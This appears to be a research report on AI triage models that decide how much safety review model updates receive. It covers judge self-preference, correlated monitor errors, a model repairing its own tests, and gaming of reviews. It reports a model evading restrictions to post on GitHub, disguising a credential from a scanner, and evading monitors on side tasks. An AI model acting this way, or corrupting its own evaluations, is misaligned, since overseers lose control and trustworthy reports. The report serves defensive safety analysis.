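Even a complete review doesn't remove all the accumulated risk. Suppose it finds an accumulated fault 80% of the time and never fails a sound model. A model that passes the review after 50 clearances would still have about a 12% chance of carrying a fault.

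### What a frozen judge costs

A frozen judge falls behind the models it judges. At the pace of four releases in seven weeks, a judge frozen for six months could be many releases out of date. It may also have to assess tools and kinds of training that did not exist when the developer built it.

No study appears to have measured how quickly such a judge loses accuracy, but comparisons of weak and strong judges give some idea. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had 12 models judge whether pieces of work met criteria that a program could also check. On simple writing instructions, such as using no commas, the small model Gemma 3 4B was right 89% of the time and GPT-5 was right 91% of the time. When judging whether code would pass a test, Gemma was right 46% of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin, and GPT-5 was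 right 97% of the time.

An old judge may still be able to check that a change record is complete long after it stops being useful for judging a new agent's code. A developer could let newer, unreviewed models send updates to full review but let only the frozen judge clear them. This would flag more updates, but people could check the newer models' warnings.

### The same problem in compilers

Programmers have faced a very similar problem since the 1970s. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary file that a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a hidden fault can use this arrangement to survive:

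1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the login program and makes it accept a secret password.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into it.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

The source no longer contains the additions, but the installed compiler puts them back whenever it compiles a new version of itself, so even the most careful reading of the source won't reveal them.

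A triage model that clears its own updates could preserve a fault in a similar way. The change record is like the source code, and the model's weights are like the binary. Nobody would have to plant the fault. If a triage model underrated the danger of one kind of training data, it would clear updates trained on that data, including updates to itself.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect Thompson's attack using a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the second compiler:

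1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A, which shows that the compiler can reproduce itself.
2. Compile s with T, and call the result X. X will usually differ from A as a file, because different compilers produce different binaries. But it should do the same job, because it comes from the same source.
3. Compile s with X, and call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A contains a Trojan horse that is missing from s, Y will lack it, so Y and A will differ. If they match, s accurately describes A. T may be slow or even malicious, as long as it does not interfere with this test. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both A and T, and the defender can choose T after the attack.

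*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports a formal proof of the method and successful tests on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one. A match means that people can learn what a compiler does by reading its source, but they still have to read it to find out whether the compiler is harmless.

Wheeler also explains why switching to the second compiler would not solve the problem, because everyone would then have to trust that one completely. For the same reason, an AI developer would gain more from adding another company's model as a check than from handing it the whole job. The second model must not have the same fault as the first, but it doesn't have to be the better judge. In a real use of Wheeler's method, programmers checked a small compiler on three operating systems. All three checks used versions of the same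 compiler, GCC, so Wheeler considers the added confidence limited.

The parallel does not hold for the final comparison. Two sound judges can disagree about an update, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that behave differently. Agreement between two judges is therefore only statistical evidence, and it is weaker if they make the same mistakes. An exact comparison is possible for some steps that involve no training. For example, a developer could have two independent programs compress the same model and check that the files match. This would reveal tampering, but not whether compression had made the model less safe.

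### How models judge their own work

Experiments show that language models tend to favour their own output. In the most recent large test, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. For each answer, the researchers computed

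D = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

A positive D means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. D compares rankings of the same answer, so a model doesn't get a higher D just for writing well. D was positive for all eight models and averaged 1.22 places. It ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was 0.97 for Claude Opus 5.

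Naming the models reduced the bias by 0.09 places, and removing the scoring criteria made little difference. The models probably respond to familiar style or reasoning, so hiding the author's name from a triage model would not help much. Physicians have not finished checking the answers, so the study shows that the judges disagreed in a consistent pattern, but not which of them were right.

This also limits what a developer can learn from tests that use labels. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. The effect was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The labels therefore had little effect on these two models' ratings, but a successor's output may look familiar to a model even without a label.

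Pombal and colleagues could measure errors because a program had already checked whether each piece of code passed its tests. They counted how often a judge wrongly marked failed tests as passed. GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models, even though it was the most accurate judge overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it 1.8 times as often with its own code, and a few models showed no bias. On the simple writing instructions, only two of the 12 models showed a statistically clear bias.

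The GPT-5 result probably arises because a model that misinterprets a problem when writing code will misinterpret it again when judging that code. For triage, this would be worse than a simple preference for its own work, since high overall accuracy could hide poor accuracy on the faults the model tends to produce. The study found a similar bias towards models from the judge's own family, so using a sibling or predecessor as the judge would only partly solve the problem. A majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

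Where the work appears in a conversation also affects how a model judges it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the same action either in a new conversation, where the user presented it, or straight after the model had produced it. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code straight after producing it as in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. More reasoning did not reliably help, and telling a model that it had written something had little effect on its own.

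A developer can easily reduce this form of bias by opening a new conversation for each triage decision. But Khullar and colleagues found much less bias when models rated actions that other models or people had produced, so a triage model tested only on other people's updates may look more reliable than it will be on updates it helped make.

### When a model repairs its own tests

All the ways of breaking the chain assume that full reviews are independent of the models under review. This is no longer entirely true. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", and that teams in a hurry may accept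 code changes they do not fully understand.

Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular because the model may have helped to repair some of the tests used to look for that evidence, but the assessment also drew on outside testers and on the model's conduct in trial use. However, the same card reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing.

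Two LessWrong posts criticised the arrangement. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* argues that the company had acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* complains that most of the card consists of "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. The second post understates the human part of the review, which included expert red-teaming, a staff survey and a critique by a separate internal team. But even a model with no hidden goals could corrupt a test, because it might conclude that a test it fails is faulty and "fix" it.

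Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* considers a future in which AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and are also good at deception. In that situation, it recommends very high standards of evidence and careful analysis of the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect". This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own. The policy also warns that widely used models inside AI companies could manipulate how those companies train the models' successors and assess their safety.

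### Which circles are vicious

Circularity is a problem if a fault in the judging model helps that fault survive and no independent check is likely to reveal it. By this standard, if a model that already contains an update clears that update, the developer should give the clearance no weight, though the model's warnings are still worth reading. The previous version is a better judge because the update cannot have damaged it, but it may still be biased towards its successor's familiar style.

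A triage model that decides how much review its own changes need is in the same position as Thompson's compiler. The simplest remedy is to require full review of every change to its weights, prompt or threshold. This will add little review work if the developer rarely changes the triage model.

Using a reviewed, frozen model to judge its successors is circular only in a weak sense. Its reliability depends on a review that none of those successors could have influenced, and the developer can measure its errors. The main danger is that it will become too weak to judge newer models.

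The practice Anthropic disclosed could become the most serious problem, because the other remedies depend on full reviews. If the model under review can change the tests without anyone checking the changes, a full review is no longer an independent check on the chain of updates before it. The developer can still use AI to repair its tests, but someone who understands the code has to approve each change, and rerunning the tests on an older model with known results would reveal some mistakes.

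## Do the triage model and the later checks miss the same things?

The triage model and the later checks probably miss the same faults more often than they would by chance, though nobody appears to have measured this for triage itself. When triage wrongly clears a harmful update, light review can still stop it before release, and live monitoring can reveal the fault afterwards. A wrong clearance does the most harm when those checks miss the fault too. How often that happens depends on how accurate each check is and whether they tend to fail on the same updates.

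### The chance that both checks miss

Suppose that triage misses a share p of harmful updates, and that light review would miss a share q if it had to judge all of them. For each harmful update, give a check a 1 if it misses the update and a 0 if it catches it. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the chance that both checks miss is

P(both miss) = pq + r√[ p(1 − p) q(1 − q) ]

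The first term is the chance if the checks fail independently, and the second is the addition from correlated misses. If both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

| Correlation r | Missed by both | Share of triage's misses that light review catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

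At a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many harmful updates get past both checks as a developer would expect from multiplying the miss rates.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for two models that judge the same claims. It also points out that the joint rate can never exceed the miss rate of the more accurate check. If light review missed 2% of harmful updates, at most 2% would get past both checks, however strong the correlation.

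### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority answer will almost never be wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the output with that of a trusted 28th version.

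Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others.

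A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown how this could happen without any contact between programmers. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on input x. For two programmers picked at random, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

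The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programs written separately will normally fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same reasoning applies to checks on updates. Suppose that 90% of harmful updates are easy to catch, and any check misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard to catch, and any check misses 55% of them. Each check then misses 10% of harmful updates overall, and 3.25% get past both of two checks. The two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.25, even though neither check influences the other. If live monitoring is added as a third check with the same miss rates, 1.7% of harmful updates still get past all three, compared with 0.1% for three independent checks.

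If different updates are hard for each check, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model in this way and shows that using diverse methods makes joint failures less likely. In the example, if the second check had its 55% miss rate on a different tenth of the updates, only 0.75% of updates would get past both checks, fewer than if their misses were independent.

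### How alike language models' mistakes are

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the 1986 experiment, and the experimenters replied that the critics had described it inaccurately. A repeat with AI programmers has since given a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents from several companies and kept the 48 programs that passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed on the same test case in 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, as Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would suggest.

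Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. But if the programs had failed independently, the majority vote would have failed on fewer than one test.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. These percentages measure how often wrong answers match, not how often models go wrong on the same questions, so they cannot be used as r in the formula.

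Shared mistakes also affect how one model judges another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often their answers agree and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Nine models then marked other models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%. This is broader than self-preference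 because it can favour another developer's model.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, a developer that upgrades both its triage model and its monitor could make each more accurate but their mistakes more correlated.

The clearest estimate of r for a group of judges comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

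n = k/[1 + (k − 1)r]

which for nine judges is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Many of the items were ambiguous, but the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on those where at least 80% of people agreed.

Other results from 2026 are less consistent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.84 within one group of frontier models after adjusting for question difficulty, but only 0.09 between Claude and Gemini. But in Kohli's panel, a Claude model and a Gemini model had the highest correlation of the 36 pairs, at 0.60. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tests common sense with trick questions, the five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group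 of weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. This fits poorly with the idea that stronger models always fail more alike.

These differences suggest that r depends on the task as well as the models, so a developer cannot take it from a published table. It is hard to measure on real updates because harmful ones are rare. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful updates, with a correlation of 0.5. A developer who tried both on ten updates known to be harmful would have a 57% chance of seeing no update that both missed. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* goes further and concludes that, for software that must almost never fail, no practical experiment can establish that separate versions fail independently.

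Gorbett and colleagues partly address the shortage of known cases by separately giving two models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. A developer could similarly ask two judges whether update A is riskier than update B, then whether B is riskier than A. This would reveal some shared errors but would miss cases where both judges consistently give the same wrong answer.

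### Where shared blindness comes from

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists six things that two AI systems can have in common: training data, model lineage, the developer's training methods, tools and context, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. In triage, these could produce correlated misses in several ways:

- Shared training data. If public text rarely describes a kind of harm, models trained on that text may underrate it, whichever company trained them.
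- A shared base model. If a developer fine-tunes the triage model and the live monitor from the same model, both may inherit its gaps. Related models can also pass on traits through data that looks meaningless.
- Shared test suites. A fault that none of the tests covers will pass every check that relies on them. The eight-question test in Domingues and colleagues' study, for example, missed a rise in discrimination.
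- Shared documents. If the engineer's change record leaves out a source of training data, every judge that relies on the record will be missing the same fact.
- Shared assumptions about what harm looks like. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were poorly suited to finding a model that flattered ordinary ones.

The model for long tasks whose internal use OpenAI paused is a more recent example of shared assumptions. OpenAI says earlier models usually stopped at a technical barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions so that it could post there.

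In another case, an automated scanner blocked the model because it detected a login credential, and the model disguised the credential from the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the result. The existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and many of the live controls examined one action at a time, so another test or control of the same kind would probably have helped little. OpenAI discovered the failures by watching the model in limited use, where it worked on long tasks that the tests had not reproduced.

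### Judges from other developers

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on some of each other's public models. Such an exchange adds another company's tests and assumptions as well as its models, so it addresses more of the causes above than using only another company's model as a judge would. But this one did not produce a figure for how often both companies' tests miss the same fault.

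The measured benefit of just using a model from another family is small. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate unknown quantities, found no detectable difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. The result is better for code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among three or five programs achieved 43% or 44% of the reliability gain that independence would have given, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

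Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. For part of the study, they trained probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

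The formula shows why such a change makes little difference. For two checks with 10% miss rates, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one check's miss rate while r stays at 0.36 cuts them to 2.9%. A developer should therefore look first for an accurate second judge, and treat its coming from a different company as a secondary benefit. The developer should also test the particular pair of models, since the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs in Gorbett and colleagues' data.

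How a developer combines the verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the majority sometimes outvoted models that had the right answer. For triage, a developer could instead send an update to full review if *any* judge flags it, so that a harmful update skips full review only if every judge misses it. This would flag more updates, because each judge adds its own false alarms. Adding judges also has diminishing returns. At Kohli's average correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

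### Signals of a different kind

A probe and a written verdict are different signals, but they may not fail independently. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced written verdicts with probes, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1% because the probes were more accurate. The two models' errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the written verdicts.

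Ghanem argues that checks without a learned model, such as fixed-rule programs and formal proofs, differ more deeply because they do not share a language model's learned patterns of what is normal. This is convincing for the faults that such checks cover. A program that compares two system prompts line by line will report a deleted safety instruction whether or not a language model would rate it as important, but it would not detect that a newly trained model had become sycophantic. It is unknown how much these checks reduce correlated misses in triage.

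Tests based on real use can also reveal problems that written tests miss. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI has used replayed conversations to find blind spots in its traditional evaluations, but they do not report how often both methods miss the same problem. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the new monitor helps catch a known kind of failure, but it does not show how many unknown kinds both the monitor and the other checks would miss.

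### Human reviewers

People also share blind spots, as the 27 programs show, but their mistakes may overlap less than those of language models. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable and draws their answers at random from the pool of labels, so it probably overstates how independent the members of a small safety team would be if they had trained together.

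Whether people and models fail on different cases matters more for triage. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a combined analysis of studies in which models graded short written answers, found no reliable link between the answers that human graders disagreed about and those that models graded poorly. That is encouraging, though grading schoolwork is very different from judging updates. The testers who felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o was slightly off are a more relevant example, because they noticed something the automated tests had missed.

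A reviewer who reads the triage model's verdict first loses much of this advantage. Ghanem notes that the reviewer's errors are then no longer independent of the model's. To avoid this, a developer can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the verdict. The developer also has to give them enough time, since reviewers who approve changes without reading them add no second check.

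### Tests kept out of triage

Reusing the same tests is the easiest cause of correlated misses to fix. Suppose an update makes a model give dangerous advice on one request in a thousand. A random set of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no such request. If triage and light review both use the same set, the chance that both miss the fault is still about 37%. If light review uses 1,000 new requests, the chance falls to 13.5%.

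Knight and Leveson took a similar precaution. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before entering the experiment, and each program got a different set, because a single set would have tended to filter out the faults that the programs had in common. In triage, a developer should likewise reserve some tests for light review, and replace them if engineers start using them to tune either the triage model or the updates.

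New samples help only with faults that this kind of test can detect. If both sets contain only single questions and the fault appears only after hours of unattended work, the second set will miss it too. The reserved tests should differ in kind as well as content, for example by including long tasks if triage relies on short ones. No published experiment shows how much this would reduce the correlation between what triage misses and what the later checks miss.

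## Would developers or models learn to make updates look safe?

Developers and models would both probably learn to do this to some degree, because a light review takes hours and a full review takes weeks. Most of this requires no dishonesty. If a team tries several versions of an update and releases the one the triage model clears for light review, it has selected for whatever that model tends to miss. No developer appears to have published data on whether developers or models game the triage of model updates, so the evidence comes from AI leaderboards, company policies, aviation, nuclear power and experiments with AI agents.

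### Teams that want a quick release

The team that makes an update usually writes its change record. An engineer could describe the same adapter as "improves answers to medical questions" or as "answers dosage questions that the old model refused". Both may be true, but the second is more likely to lead to a full review. Meta's product-risk questionnaire has the same weakness, because it is filled in by the team that wants to launch the product.

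The remedy is a change record that doesn't depend on the team's wording. Training software can log the data files, settings and starting weights, and a simple program can list every changed line of a system prompt. The engineer's summary then explains this record instead of replacing it. The record should also help with honest omissions like those of the Ericsson developers, which may well be more common than deliberate ones. But it won't show what a data set teaches a model, so misleading descriptions would be harder to write but still possible.

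A team can also deliberately split an update to avoid full review, though the same thing can happen by accident when small changes add up. Suppose an update has a 6% chance of being harmful and the threshold for full review is 2%. If the team divides it into four parts with a 1.5% chance each, all four go to light review.

Comparing each version with the reference model will catch some of this. A developer can also limit the total risk score of all updates since the last full review. The earlier test for when a full review is worthwhile, pH > R, also applies to this total, because one review can examine all those changes together. In the example, the first two parts add up to about 3%, so the second part would trigger a full review.

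Adding up the scores fails when updates are dangerous only in combination. One update might let an agent send email, and the next might give it access to customer records. Together they let the agent email those records to a stranger, which neither update allows alone. The triage model therefore has to assess the combined change as well as each update.

Developers could resubmit a harmful update until the triage model clears it. If the update has a 10% chance of clearing on each attempt, the chance that it clears at least once is 27% in three independent attempts, 65% in ten and 88% in twenty. A triage model that catches 90% of harmful updates on first submission would therefore catch only 35% if teams always tried ten times. Real attempts are less independent, because variants trained on the same data tend to share faults. But rewording the summary alone may change a language model's verdict.

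The closest precedent in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard errors too high, on average, by chance alone. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the advantage from choosing the best one is legitimate. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they checked the effect by entering private variants of their own.

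Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and cap the number of variants a company can test at once, for example at three. The equivalent in triage is a log linking each submission to its earlier versions. A developer could go further and treat every variant of a flagged update as flagged until someone outside the team agrees that the reported problem is fixed. A harmful update would then get its 10% chance only once, unless that person made a mistake. Teams could still repair faults and resubmit, which triage should encourage. Nobody appears to have tested these limits on model updates.

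Penalties for misdescription would back up the other remedies, but they have to be large if detection is unlikely. If a false description saves a team G days and auditors catch it with probability a, a penalty of P days deters the team only when

aP > G

Suppose a false description saves a team 20 working days and auditors catch one in ten. To deter false descriptions, the penalty has to make a team that is caught lose more than 200 working days, and delaying a single update is unlikely to do that. Taking away the team's access to light review for six months might be enough. A team that makes two updates a month would face up to 12 extra full reviews, or about 240 working days of reviewing.

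Meta applies a similar penalty to automated runbooks, permanently blocking some that have caused incidents. No study appears to have tested such penalties on engineering teams. A developer should punish false or missing statements rather than harmful outcomes, because otherwise an engineer who discovers a fault after release has a reason to keep quiet.

### Companies that set their own thresholds

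A company has similar incentives to its teams, and it also writes the definitions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's own account of this problem in its older policy. A model that crossed a higher capability threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause in development, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. This could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

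Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping its commitment to pause, so it had a reason to stress the problem. The post gives no example of Anthropic wrongly holding back a declaration. But the incentive is hard to dispute, and it would apply to any developer with a similar rule.

Williams and Freund also consider what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the commitment but used the policy's escape clause, which allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The company would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Triage raises a similar concern because it also depends on how much risk a new version adds.

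Anthropic's solution was to reduce the consequences of an unwelcome finding, so it now publishes its assessment of the risk without implying that a bad result will stop development. This probably makes it easier for the company to be candid, but a candid finding may also have less effect. Williams and Freund observe that the new arrangement still relies largely on self-reporting, with Anthropic "grading its own homework". An outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but the risk reports themselves must be independently reviewed only in narrow circumstances.

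For triage, making full reviews less disruptive would help, for example by keeping some reviewers free for flagged updates. Someone who isn't responsible for release dates should also set the threshold for a full review and record the reason for any change to it.

A 2025 dispute over GPT-4.1 shows that whether a company publishes a safety report can depend on how it defines a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April without a system card, though it said the model outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", so there would be no separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, some researchers accused the company of lowering its transparency standards. OpenAI replied that the model introduced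 no new modalities (such as audio or images) or ways of interacting with it.

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, then found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, and one company's test is limited evidence. If SplxAI was right, the update was exempt from a public report under a capability-based definition even though its safeguards had become weaker.

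The dispute was about publication, so it does not show that OpenAI skipped any tests. OpenAI's reasoning was defensible, since a model less capable than one already reviewed may well pose less risk of catastrophe. But when a developer decides what counts as "frontier" at the time of release, outsiders cannot tell whether it exempted a model on principle or for convenience. They could judge this more easily if the developer published its definition beforehand and had someone outside the release team apply it.

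### Boeing and San Onofre

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a manufacturer presenting a change as smaller than it was. The aircraft's new, larger engines affected its handling in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report* concluded that Boeing "sought to diminish focus on MCAS as a new system", as quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Boeing's aim was to avoid closer scrutiny by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and more training for pilots. In 2013, Boeing employees described MCAS as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. Boeing also had a financial motive, because its contract with Southwest Airlines required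 it to discount the planes if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it would also work at low speeds. AirInsight recounts the committee's finding that, within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA agreed, so pilots did not learn that the system existed. Boeing also failed to re-evaluate the redesigned system.

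The Boeing case shows the danger of letting change records go out of date. If a team alters an update after triage has cleared it, the clearance should lapse, and the new version needs a new record. The case also supports requiring teams to hand over all their test results. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, while federal guidelines assume pilots take four. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing was not required to share that result, and that the committee thought it should have been.

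The case is limited evidence. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff wrote the report and that it blames the FAA as well as Boeing. The FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the manual, so it might have approved the system even if Boeing had described it more candidly. One disaster also can't show how often manufacturers understate changes.

The replacement of steam generators at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California is a closer parallel to triage. Under the US rule 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's owner decides for itself whether a change meets the criteria for going ahead without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One criterion is that the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. Southern California Edison, the plant's owner, applied the rule to the replacement and concluded that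 the new design did not need a licence amendment. In January 2012, soon after the replacement, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

In 2012 an NRC inspection team questioned whether Edison's evaluation had departed from the approved methods of calculation, which could have required prior approval. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had missed an opportunity to identify the weaknesses in Edison's use of the rule when its inspectors reviewed it in 2009.

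San Onofre shows that an owner's screening can let a major change avoid full review, and that an inspector who samples the paperwork may not notice. It does not show that Edison set out to deceive anyone. A full review might not have found the fault either, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the flow conditions that made the tubes vibrate, and reviewers who relied on it could have made the same mistake.

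### Training against the triage score

A triage score can become less informative even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Suppose a developer trains 40 adapters and keeps the one with the lowest risk score. That adapter may be safer than the others, or it may have a fault that the triage model fails to detect. The second possibility matters more when the developer chooses from more adapters.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in a controlled setting. One scoring model stood in for true human judgement, and a second, less accurate one learned to imitate it. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against the imitation, either by choosing the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning. True quality rose at first and then fell, even as the imitation's score kept improving. When the researchers chose the best of n answers,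 the change in true quality followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual output, and α and β are constants that depend on the scoring model. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the selected answers are worse than unselected ones.

For the best of n answers, the distance d is given by d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2, and choosing from 1,000 gives about 2.4, so a hundred times as many candidates only doubles the distance. If updates behave similarly, picking from a few adapters by hand puts mild pressure on a triage score. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. The experiment tested answers rather than updates, so nobody knows where the peak would be for a triage score.

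Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour raised the imitation's score at a given distance from that behaviour but did not measurably improve true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall with a training method that uses no separate scoring model.

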